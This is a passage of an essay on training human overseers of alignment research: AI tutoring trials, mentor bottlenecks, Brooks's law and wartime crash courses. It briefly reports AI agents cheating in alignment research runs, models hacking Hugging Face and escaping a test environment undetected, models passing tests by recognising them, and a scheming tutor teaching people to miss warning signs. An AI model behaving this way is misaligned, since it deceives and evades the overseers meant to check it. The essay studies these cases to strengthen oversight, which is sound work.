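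*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a moderate benefit. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the week-later result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average gain across 14 other experiments was 0.19. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student ahead of about 58% of those without AI, which is useful but much smaller than Kestin's result.

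### Why AI helps some learners more than others

People learn from AI when it explains things and gives them feedback on their own attempts, but they learn little when it does the work for them. Contractor and Reyes show this with a simple model of a student writing an essay. With AI as a tutor, the student learns more from each minute of reading and so has a reason to read more. Having AI write the essay removes much of the reward for effort, because the grade no longer depends on what the student knows.

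In their model, students let the AI write an essay once its version is good enough compared with what they would have written themselves. Better models will make better tutors, but they will also tempt more people to stop doing the work. Most of the trials used models from 2023 to 2025, so both effects could be stronger now.

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial used the assistant in six ways:

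| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
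| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Even so, those who asked only about concepts scored about the same as people without AI. They had run into many errors and fixed them without help, as the people without AI had to. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from working through these errors.

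Contractor and Reyes saw a similar pattern. A few of their students had AI do the work, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those by students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the advantage had disappeared.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers randomly varied the price of AI help. People improved by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. The explanation predicts this order, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

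Withholding answers, as the Turkish tutor did, isn't always the best approach. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which Cao and colleagues gave 199 college students feedback from GPT-5. Students who got the answer and an explanation immediately learned more than those who got hints first. In another trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave nearly 7,000 American pupils a maths platform with or without an AI tutor. The tutor, which offered hints and explanations, slowed pupils' practice and didn't improve their overall learning.

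Learners are also poor judges of whether a tutor works. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues in which 344 English pupils studied with a chatbot, notes or both. The pupils preferred the chatbot but learned least when they used it alone. A training programme for overseers would need to test its recruits, because their satisfaction with a tutor could be misleading.

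### Trials with professionals

AI tutors can match human experts at teaching some practical skills. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four small studies of simulated surgery, with 268 participants. Those with an AI tutor earned slightly higher skill ratings than those with an expert instructor, but the evidence is of low certainty. In *StudentBench* (2026), paid adult participants improved as much on material from the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, with AI tutoring as with human tutoring. The trial had no group that practised alone, so it doesn't show how much either kind of tutoring added.

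An AI tutor no better than a human one could still help a surge, because a company could run as many copies as it likes and teach many more people at once, even if each person took as long to train as before.

Lawyers have had mixed results with AI. Law professors at the University of Minnesota ran a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. Some used AI from the start of an exercise and some only for final edits, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used it early did better later, even without it. The professors had expected otherwise. One of them, Daniel Schwarcz, suggests that legal training had taught the students to question an answer.

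Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to be the registration for the same trial, shows that participants also had to critique existing drafts, a task much closer to an overseer's job than a physics test is.

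Experienced people may learn more from AI because they can tell which of its suggestions are worth keeping. If so, AI tutoring would favour a surge of experienced scientists over one of new graduates. But the senior patent lawyers were working in their own field of expertise, and a biologist recruited to judge alignment research would not be.

Using AI could also make people who are already skilled worse at their work. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. After several medical centres introduced AI, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed too, so the study doesn't prove AI was the cause. It is still a reason for overseers, including those trained years before crunch time, to review some work without AI.

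### How much time a tutor could save

The trials measure how much people learn in a fixed time, but they can give a rough idea of how much sooner people would reach a fixed level. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the study session raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations without AI, and access to AI added 0.28. If students learn at a steady rate, those with AI would need about 27 minutes to learn what the others learned in 35, a saving of a little over a fifth. Kestin's tutor saved more than half the time.

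An experienced scientist might need one to three months to learn the technical background for overseeing alignment research. At these rates, an AI tutor would save one to six weeks, perhaps slightly more. The subject should suit AI tutoring well. Anand and Idan had 179 students, mostly engineers, study machine learning and language models for three days. Walker and colleagues report that the students with ChatGPT learned more. But the scientist's whole training might take 9 to 21 months, and a new graduate's might take 28 to 48. Even a tutor that taught all the background instantly would take no more than three months off either figure.

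A graduate spends most of their time on supervised work that develops research taste, which none of these trials measured. They mostly tested known material with agreed answers, over hours or weeks. Walker and colleagues found no good evidence on whether gains from AI last over longer periods. In one longer study, Barcaui had 85 business students in Brazil prepare a presentation. Those who used ChatGPT took 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Someone who trains in the autumn for a job that starts in the spring would have to remember the material for longer than that.

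Learning on the job has a similar risk. A new overseer who directs a team of agents lets AI do most of the work, so their results could look excellent while they learn very little. They would probably learn more if they had to write down what they expected from each experiment, and where it might go wrong, before seeing the agents' analysis.

### Practising on planted flaws

Supporters of a surge can reasonably reply that AI could make the practice cases as well as explain the material. An agent could plant a flaw in a sound study, such as a test question that also appears in the training data. The trainee would review the study, decide whether to believe it, and learn the answer within minutes. This would supply the quick, clear feedback that reliable intuition depends on. Someone who reviewed three studies every working day for 12 weeks would see 180 answers, compared with the dozen or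 so outcomes a researcher might see in three years of projects.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this method for research judgement. In the closest test, Singh and colleagues asked 97 graduate students in data science to write hints that would help someone fix faulty code. According to a summary by Walker and colleagues, students who saw AI's hints after submitting their own became better at identifying errors during the exercise, but they did no better on a later test than students who had practised without AI. The AI was GPT-4, and a more capable tutor with more time might have done better.

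Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people checked factual claims with AI. Participants were more accurate while they had AI's help, but their accuracy before getting help didn't measurably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so something other than AI could explain the decline.

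Feedback on mathematical proofs has had mixed results. Walker and colleagues report that in a trial by Zhao and colleagues, students who got AI feedback scored about 11 points higher than students who assessed their own work. When Chen and colleagues (2025) gave students on a university course feedback on their proofs, the students' homework improved but their exam results didn't. Proofs are also an easier case than alignment research because there is a right answer.

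Artificial cases could also teach people to be too suspicious. In the August study of automated alignment research, only about 2.4% of runs involved cheating. Suppose a trainee catches 90% of flawed studies and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. Nine out of ten of the trainee's objections would be correct if half the studies were flawed, as in a practice set, but fewer than one in five would be correct if only 2.4% were flawed, as might be true of real studies. The trainee would therefore need to practice on mostly sound work, and would have to read more to find each flaw.

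Planted flaws would be best for teaching people to check execution and inference. They wouldn't do much to teach people which questions are worth asking, because nobody can write an answer key for that.

### When the tutor makes the same mistakes

An AI tutor can only plant flaws it understands. If the agents doing the research come from the same model, they will probably share many of its blind spots, and the resulting errors are the ones a human overseer most needs to catch. The tutor might also mark a correct objection as wrong and teach the trainee to stop raising it.

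Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of studies contains 100 flaws and the model can recognise 80 of them. A trainee taught by this model learns to catch 90% of those 80 but only 10% of the other 20. A reviewer without this training catches 50% of the 80 and 30% of the 20. The trainee will do much better on the tutor's tests. But if an AI reviewer based on the same model removes the 80 flaws before any person sees the studies, the trainee will find two of the remaining 20 and the other reviewer six.

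Such errors may not have done much damage in the best-known trials because people gave the tutors the answers. Kestin's team gave their tutor all the correct solutions. KQED reports that in the Turkish trial, the ordinary chatbot got only half the maths problems right and used a wrong method 42% of the time, while the tutor version had the solutions. Today's models would rarely get school maths wrong, but nobody can give a tutor the solutions to alignment.

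People absorb some of AI's errors. Trattner cites research by DeVerna and colleagues in which imperfect AI fact-checking could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using it.

The best remedy is probably to use cases whose answers don't depend on an AI's opinion. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden fault, then have agents write a study that concludes the model is safe. The trainee would work out why the study missed the fault, and the researchers would know the answer because they had put the fault there. This works only for faults that people have thought of and know how to create.

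Real mistakes would be even better. The weak-to-strong method that disappointed in production is already one useful example. Whenever an experienced researcher finds an error that AI reviewers missed, it would be worth saving the study, the agents' records and an explanation of what revealed the error. A late surge would benefit from this collection, but people who can already find such errors have to build it before the surge begins.

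Using a tutor from a different company might help too, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text and probably share some mistakes. It would offer some protection against a scheming model that taught people to overlook the signs. Trainees could also form their own view before asking the AI. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Islam and colleagues in which 42 undergraduates used AI under one of three sets of rules. Students who had to answer before consulting the AI rated it as less credible than those with unrestricted access did. Lower trust helps only when the AI is wrong, and the trial didn't establish whether the students got better at noticing its mistakes.

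### A trial that would settle it

A short trial could show whether AI tutoring is good enough for a surge to rely on. The participants should be people a surge would recruit, such as scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience outside alignment research. They would train full-time for 12 weeks in three randomly assigned groups. One group would have an AI tutor that explains papers, sets cases with planted flaws and discusses the answers. Another would have a human mentor for an hour a week, as MATS fellows do. The third would work through the same cases alone, using an answer key, to show whether the tutor adds anything beyond practice with the cases.

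With 64 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is typical of the trials so far, would take almost 400 people per group. But a gain that small probably wouldn't change anyone's plans.

Four weeks after the training ended, everyone would review a new set of alignment studies with their code and experimental records. Some of the studies would have hidden flaws, but participants wouldn't know what proportion. People with no part in building the tutor would choose the flaws, and at least half should be ones that the best AI reviewers had missed. The score would count false alarms as well as flaws found. Experienced alignment researchers would take the same test to set a standard.

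Trattner has proposed a similar design for fact-checking, and recommends measuring two effects separately. These are whether practice with AI improves people's later judgement of new claims without it, and how much difference it makes to have the tool available at the time. Overseers will normally have AI, so participants should review a second set of studies with it. The organisers would also need to record screens or hold the unaided test in person, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

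The most important result would be how many flaws each group found that AI reviewers had missed. If the AI-tutored recruits came close to the experienced researchers on these, a funder could reasonably save much of its training budget for a surge. If they came close only on flaws that AI reviewers also catch, they would add little to the AI, and the case for training people under mentors now would be stronger. If the mentored group did no better, 12 weeks would be too short for either kind of training. None of these results would show whether the recruits could choose good research directions or judge systems far more capable than today's.

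At the stipend MATS pays, 192 participants would cost about $3.7 million, roughly 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to its AI portfolio in 2025. Computing, mentoring and preparing the flawed studies would cost extra, and the last two would take time from experienced researchers, who are already scarce. If recruitment began in January 2027, training could run from April to June and the test could take place in late July. With results in September, a company would have about six months before March 2028, enough time to recruit one more group and give them the same 12 weeks of training.

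## How fast can organisations absorb newcomers?

Even after twelve weeks of good tutoring, a recruit would still be new to the job. An AI company can sign two hundred contracts in a month, but someone, usually a senior researcher, then has to give each newcomer a suitable task, answer their questions and check their work. The senior researcher does less research in the meantime, so hiring slows a team down before it speeds it up. The number of newcomers an organisation can make productive depends largely on how many experienced people it already has, which it can't quickly increase by spending more.

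### What employers told MATS

The fullest account of this problem in AI safety comes from 23 interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Interviewees at technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, which limits growth even where there is money to hire.

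Organisations look for people who need almost no supervision. They rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know, because a bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". This would be awkward in a surge, because a biologist with ten years' experience may have excellent references from people nobody in alignment research has heard of.

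Employers also told MATS that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Yet some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. A trial that short probably won't show whether somebody would notice that a team's results are wrong, though it may well show whether they fit into the team.

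AI tools seem to have made experience more valuable so far. Teams at the leading companies reported that senior engineers get much more out of these tools than juniors do. Seniors notice when AI has designed code badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it. Employers expected to want fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

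A few of the obstacles were only bureaucratic. Some large organisations had enough supervisors to grow but couldn't get permission to add staff. In an emergency, a chief executive could presumably grant it quickly.

MATS describes the findings as impressions rather than measurements, and doesn't report how many interviewees made each point. It chose the organisations itself. It also runs training programmes, so it benefits if employers value long observation and references from mentors. It hadn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had proved. The shortage of supervisors is more believable than the other findings because it weakens the case for simply adding fellowship places.

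Job adverts suggest the same. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. But those senior titles include directors and chiefs of staff as well as researchers, and organisations fill many jobs without advertising them. Adverts also show whom employers want to hire, which may differ from how many people they could train.

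### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but he had good reasons for it. Newcomers need training, which takes experienced people away from the work. The manager has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what people have already done. And a larger team spends more time keeping its members informed.

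His example is a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months of work. The first quarter takes two months instead of one. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two keep working, so seven person-months remain at the end of that month. The five people can do only five of those in the last month, so the project misses its deadline.

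On these numbers alone, the larger team would still finish about two and a half weeks sooner than the original three. Brooks thinks the project would be just as late, because dividing the work again and testing it for longer would use up the gain. The result depends heavily on how much time is left. On a two-year project, two extra people who need a month of training would easily make up for the time spent training them. In a crunch time of six months to a year they might not, and overseers need far more than a month of training.

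If everybody on a team has to coordinate with everybody else, the amount of coordination grows faster than the team. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If each pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each person spends two and a quarter hours a week on these conversations in the team of ten, and four and three-quarter hours in the team of twenty. Managers can avoid much of this by splitting the team. With two groups of ten whose leaders talk to each other, only 91 pairs need to talk, although people in one group may miss something that the other group knows.

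The problem doesn't arise when people can divide the work into parts that don't depend on each other. Brooks's examples are reaping wheat and picking cotton. Auditing agents' records is fairly similar, because ten newcomers can check a hundred records each without talking much, and ten more can check another thousand. A safety assessment is harder to divide, because if ten reviewers read one paper each, nobody may notice a doubtful assumption that all ten papers share. A surge could therefore add auditors much more easily than people to weigh the evidence as a whole.

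Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, looked for Brooks's effect in 201 open-source projects that together had more than 100,000 developers. Developers in larger teams produced less on average, and changes in how people collaborated could explain the decline. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a paper on why such findings conflict, reports that the result held across several measures of productivity. Other studies had found that people in larger teams produce more. Gote and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to poor data, since only 1.4% of the repositories in the database they used were original, collaborative projects.

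The study doesn't show that adding people lowers a team's total output, which can rise while output per person falls. Large open-source projects also attract many occasional contributors, who lower the average without slowing anyone else down. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes research in which projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and integrated occasional contributions from the rest. Brooks had recommended a similar structure, which he compared to a surgeon with a supporting team. A company could organise overseers this way, with a few senior researchers who know the whole assessment and many newcomers who check parts of it, but it would need the senior researchers first.

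### How quickly mentors could multiply

A simple model shows why the starting number of mentors matters so much. Suppose 20 senior alignment researchers take on three trainees each, and all 60 trainees are ready to mentor after two years. There are then 80 mentors, who can take on 240 more trainees, so after four years there are 320 mentors. The number of mentors quadruples every two years, so after *t* years it is 20 × 4^(*t*/2).

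This assumes that every trainee succeeds, stays and wants to mentor, and that someone pays for all the jobs. It also assumes that two years is enough, which seems realistic for an experienced scientist but not for a new graduate. Three trainees per mentor is a guess. Neel Nanda has mentored many more people than that, but guiding someone through a short project takes much less time than training an overseer. Finding trainees is the smallest difficulty, since more than 2,000 people are likely to finish research fellowships in 2026.

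The table shows what happens when some people leave and when AI takes over part of the supervision. The losses are invented but not extreme. Every two years, a quarter of the mentors leave and only half of the trainees become mentors. The AI rows assume that AI answers enough of the trainees' questions for each mentor to take six trainees instead of three.

| Assumptions | People absorbed at the start | Mentors after two years | Mentors after four years |
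|---|---|---|---|
| Three trainees per mentor, no losses | 60 | 80 | 320 |
| Three trainees per mentor, with losses | 60 | 45 | 101 |
| Six trainees per mentor, no losses | 120 | 140 | 980 |
| Six trainees per mentor, with losses | 120 | 75 | 281 |

The losses remove more than two-thirds of the mentors the field would otherwise have after four years. Early departures reduce the number most, because without losses each of the original 20 mentors would account for 16 of the eventual 320, counting themselves, their trainees and their trainees' trainees.

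A single company can lose people even faster than this. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 roughly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Senior people who have left since include Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Heidecke left as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The field loses fewer mentors than the company does, because some of them continue their work elsewhere, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic. But a company that needs overseers for its own models can't easily use a mentor who now works for a competitor.

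AI has already taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the sessions several of its teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell. This help was technical troubleshooting, but a mentor also has to tell a trainee when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion.

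The tools could even make supervision harder. A trainee with four agents produces far more for a mentor to read than a trainee working alone, and juniors seem to be bad at noticing the agents' mistakes. If each mentor could therefore supervise only two trainees, there would be 180 mentors after four years instead of 320.

With a two-year cycle, nobody who starts now will be a mentor by March 2028. There will still be at most 20 mentors, and only AI could enable them to take on more people. This is a reason to wait if crunch time comes that soon. If it comes later, the benefits of earlier training and AI help multiply. If each mentor can take six people, 80 mentors could absorb 480 newcomers in a surge, while the original 20 could absorb 120.

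### Vetting, access and internal systems

Newcomers need access to the model as well as good supervision. AI companies have to guard against employees who might steal a model or leak its secrets, and hiring hundreds of strangers in a hurry gives a spy a better chance of getting in. There don't seem to be public figures on how long the companies take to vet people, but government security clearances can take months.

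Even established staff can lose access to models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have hacking abilities at the "critical" level, the most dangerous in its safety framework. It then required stricter security for any work on Astra. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was also reducing default access for staff and systems.

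The company moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, which is encouraging. But the models that most need overseers will generally have the tightest restrictions, so new overseers would arrive just when access was hardest to get.

Newcomers would also have to learn what they may tell other people. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI fired several safety researchers in October 2026. The researchers claimed that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Whoever was right, a newcomer who isn't sure of the rules may hesitate to ask an outside expert for a second opinion, which is often what an inexperienced reviewer most needs.

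Some of the necessary knowledge exists only inside the companies. The people MATS interviewed distinguished safety research from putting its results into a product. An engineer doing the latter might have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS found that nobody can study this work from outside, and that companies fill such jobs mostly with engineers they already employ. One suggestion from the interviews was to let fellows practise on large codebases and shared computing clusters.

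A company could remove some of these delays cheaply by vetting a few hundred scientists in advance and bringing each of them in for a couple of weeks a year to work with its tools. They would keep their other careers, and in a surge they would at least have passes, accounts and some idea of whom to ask. This would do little to improve their judgement, but it could save weeks or months when time matters most.

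### Moving the company's own engineers

A defender of surge training could reasonably reply that the company needn't hire outsiders, because it already employs many engineers who have passed its vetting, know its systems and use agents every day. It could move them to safety work within days.

Companies can change direction that fast. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI on important benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red". According to the news site American Bazaar, OpenAI shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Futurism reported that Altman has also said OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" hiring, partly to avoid taking on people whom AI would soon make unnecessary. A company that reluctant to hire would probably look for alignment researchers among its own staff first.

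OpenAI did something closer to a safety surge in August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused some training and shifted resources towards safety. The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* reported that those resources included a significant number of researchers. In the remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Altman mentioned only computing power. None of these accounts gives the number of people who moved or describes how well they did.

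Much of that August's work suited engineers. OpenAI isolated the code its models write, cut risky experiments off from the internet and extended its monitoring to more of its training. Engineers can test whether a barrier holds or whether the monitoring covers every run without years of alignment research. For this part of safety work, redeploying existing engineers looks better than early training or a surge of outsiders.

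It looks weaker for judging whether a model is safe. An engineer who has spent years improving scores will naturally look for a score to improve, and may not ask whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Knowing the systems doesn't guarantee that people notice what is wrong with them. OpenAI had plenty of people who knew its systems, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that its models' escape from their test environment went undetected for months. OpenAI had been monitoring only some of the runs in which models used tools.

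Engineers may also be less impartial than outside recruits, because they would have more reasons to hope that the model passes. Some would be judging a model they had helped to build, while holding shares in the company and being expected back on their old team.

Researchers who have spent years running experiments on AI models would have the least to learn, so they would be the fastest group to train. This is a guess, but they could skip the technical basics and perhaps most of the retraining in alignment experiments, which would leave mainly the supervised work in which they develop and prove their judgement. Engineers who have never designed an experiment would take longer.

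Staff transferred from other work would all still need mentors. If a company moved 200 people to alignment research and had 20 senior researchers to guide them, each senior researcher would have ten trainees, more than three times as many as in the model. The company would do better to move about 60 into research and put the others on security and monitoring.

Whether they stayed there would depend on the company's leaders. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up the seven-person team and moved its members to other teams, although the team's job was to promote the company's mission, not to do technical research. OpenAI later divided responsibility for assessing catastrophic risks among several existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. The Next Web points out that no single team now has a view of all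 the risks, though OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team that previously did.

When OpenAI restricted Astra during the August slowdown, its researchers ran more training and experiments on other models, and within a week this made up for about 85% of the fall in Astra's use of computing power. Engineers who move to safety in an emergency could gradually return to their old work in much the same way unless somebody senior is determined to keep them on safety.

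## How well has emergency training worked in other fields?

Armed forces and intelligence services have often had to train people in a hurry, and the Second World War left good records of both success and failure. It seems to have mattered whether the job was narrow, whether mistakes showed up quickly, whether experienced teachers already existed, and whether recruits had related skills.

We can't estimate how often emergency training works from these cases, because historians write about programmes that helped to win a war, while a course that produced nobody useful may be recorded only in an old budget. The cases are better evidence about the conditions that make short training possible.

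### Japanese in six months

When Britain declared war on Japan in December 1941, its codebreakers had hardly anyone who could read Japanese. Language experts thought it would take at least three years to train more linguists, according to the US National Security Agency's biography *Brigadier John Tiltman* (2007). MK Heritage, a local history site, puts the estimate at five years. Tiltman, one of Britain's leading codebreakers, thought six months would be enough because his linguists wouldn't need to speak the language and the messages used a limited vocabulary in predictable ways.

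Tiltman recruited Oswald Tuck, a retired naval officer who had begun learning Japanese about forty years earlier, to teach in rooms above a gas showroom in Bedford. The first class of 23 started in February 1942 and finished in under five months, and some of its best students helped Tuck teach the later courses. Most recruits were students of Latin and Greek from Oxford and Cambridge. Stephen Mercado, a retired CIA language officer, explains in the CIA's review of *Eavesdropping on the Emperor* that recruiters valued classicists' general ability and their skill at "decoding" texts. Classicists were also still available, because the government had already called up most scientists and modern linguists. The school eventually trained more than 220 people.

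The biography is openly admiring and calls the school a great success. Its graduates worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreakers' wartime base, and for the Foreign Office and the Indian government. Critics complained that the graduates couldn't speak Japanese and might miss subtle meanings. Tiltman generally ignored these complaints because the course had never aimed to teach either skill.

Subtle meanings can matter a great deal, however. In 1925, when Tiltman was working in British India, a translator rendered a Soviet message as a question about what Moscow planned "with a view to the occupation of Waziristan", which suggested that Soviet troops might invade the area. The authorities asked for a check because they knew that an army couldn't cross the mountains quickly. Tiltman knew less Russian than the translator but was more careful, and he saw that the phrase meant "in view of the occupation".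 The Soviet ambassador only wanted to know how to react to a British expedition. If the mistranslation had been more plausible, the authorities might never have noticed it.

Some other wartime courses were brutal, and Mercado writes that many students of Japanese folded under the pressure. He quotes an instructor on an 11-week course in listening to radio transmissions, who said that after the fifth week students were "either carried away screaming or they're nipponified". Mercado also writes that British linguists' translations led to the destruction of an entire Japanese convoy in November 1944. But the linguists came from several schools, so Bedford was not responsible for all their successes. For example, in April 1942, while the first Bedford class was still studying, a translated message helped most of Britain's Eastern Fleet escape a stronger Japanese force.

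The students we hear from are the ones who did well. Several became professors of Japanese or wrote memoirs, while those who dropped out of the training had little reason to write about it.

*Frank Daniels' report on the wartime Japanese courses at SOAS* (Kornicki, 2018) describes how London's School of Oriental and African Studies tried and failed to persuade the British government to begin Japanese training well before the war. Although the Bedford course went as planned, it supplied nobody for the first six months of the war with Japan.

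### Codebreakers took longer

Tiltman was behind this very successful crash course, but he was much less optimistic about training people for the related job of codebreaking. He set up a basic course for wartime recruits, but he believed that codebreaking ability was innate and that training could only strengthen it.

Bedford's graduates usually knew what kind of text they were working on and what a finished translation should look like. Somebody facing a new cipher first had to work out what it was, and even experts could get this wrong. In 1935 Tiltman spent weeks on what he thought was a secret Japanese military code. A friend who knew Chinese then told him it was the public code for sending Chinese characters by telegraph. An overseer judging a whole safety assessment has a similar problem, because a careful analysis is of little use if everyone has misunderstood what they are looking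 at.

Tiltman also found it hard to hand over a problem he had already solved. By 1937 he had made enough progress on a Japanese army cipher to want staff in Hong Kong to take over the routine work, but they lacked experience and confidence, and the Japanese changed part of the system every six to nine months. The handover didn't succeed until 1939, when Tiltman also sent out a couple of codebreakers he had trained himself. AI companies replace their models at least that often, so new overseers would also have to keep adapting to changes.

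Britain made one small preparation that resembles vetting scientists before a surge. By 1939 its codebreaking agency had given 24 scholars from Oxford and Cambridge a week-long introduction to the work and put them in reserve. Tiltman, who lectured on the course, remembered Alan Turing as one of the group. A week was too short to learn to break ciphers, but the agency knew whom to call when war came.

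### How America trained its pilots

Before World War II, American army pilots trained for 12 months. By early 1942 the course took 27 weeks, according to *Individual Training of Flying Personnel*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Flying time fell by a much smaller proportion. The middle stage of the course went from 100 flying hours to between 70 and 75, and the stages before and after it lost only about five hours each.

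The 27 weeks also leave out a lot of training. Recruits first spent four weeks, later extended to nine or ten, on physical training and classroom subjects such as maths and map reading. After earning their wings, they spent five to ten weeks learning to fly combat aircraft, then about twelve weeks training with a crew or unit. A pilot wasn't ready for combat until at least a year after starting flying lessons. That year is the right comparison for anyone who uses the wartime pilots to argue for a 12-week course in alignment.

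The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Forging Combat Pilots* reports that 191,654 cadets earned their wings between January 1941 and August 1945, while 132,993, or about 41% of the total, failed or died in training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Wanted Wings* reports that producing 30,000 pilots a year required 60,000 candidates and 300,000 applicants. At the same rates, a company that wanted 100 overseers would need 1,000 applicants and would have to start training 200 of them. Finding the applicants would be easy, since MATS had over 2,000 for a single cohort. The bigger problem would be the time mentors spent on the 100 who failed.

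The army also had to relax its entry requirements. Before Pearl Harbor it had wanted cadets with at least two years of college, according to *Procurement at Flood Tide*, another chapter of the official history. With lower standards, the army had to teach many recruits basic maths and physics itself. Some of the instructors it hired for this knew almost nothing about these subjects and had to learn them on the job.

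Flying instructors were easier to find, because America already had good civilian flying schools. The army contracted with nine in mid-1939 and 63 by 1943, according to the museum's *Flight Training on the Eve of WWII*. Civilians taught the first stage, and military instructors taught most of the rest. Alignment research has no comparable supply of teachers outside the field, though university machine-learning departments could probably teach some of the technical background.

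*The Foundations of a War Training Program*, also from the official history, dates America's first plans for expansion to autumn 1938, more than three years before Pearl Harbor. In July 1939 the army aimed to train 1,200 new pilots a year, six times the previous rate, and by March 1941 its target was 30,000 a year. So the programme is better evidence for building up early and then expanding quickly than for waiting until an emergency begins.

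Even so, recruitment got far ahead of training. By December 1942 about 93,000 men were waiting to begin, and many had been waiting for six or seven months. The army sent more than 60,000 recruits to colleges the following spring, largely to keep them occupied. In 1944 it needed fewer new pilots than it had expected, and some recruits waited almost a year without learning to fly. A company that recruited people faster than it could train them at the start of crunch time could lose people in the same way.

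Until late 1943, graduates had too little practice in flying by instruments, which they needed at night and in bad weather, partly because training officers still thought in peacetime terms and gave priority to manoeuvres that pilots could perform by sight. The army also taught an inferior method of instrument flying, which it replaced in June 1943 after its instructors saw the one the navy had developed. Experienced teachers had therefore been passing on outdated habits, and someone who learned alignment research on much weaker models could do the same.

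Sending pilots to the front at least tested their training. During 1943 the army spent more of the course on basic aircraft handling, which left graduates weak in formation and instrument flying. Combat units complained, and the army changed the course in May 1944. Overseers would get much less of this feedback, because a dangerous model that passed their review might show no sign of danger for a long time.

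### How Japan ran out of them

Japan began the war with excellent pilots, but not many of them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) found that the average army pilot had about 500 hours of flying before entering combat and the average navy pilot 650. According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2016), the navy expected a short war and wanted the best pilots it could get, and the 29 it lost at Pearl Harbor were more than a quarter of a year's graduates.

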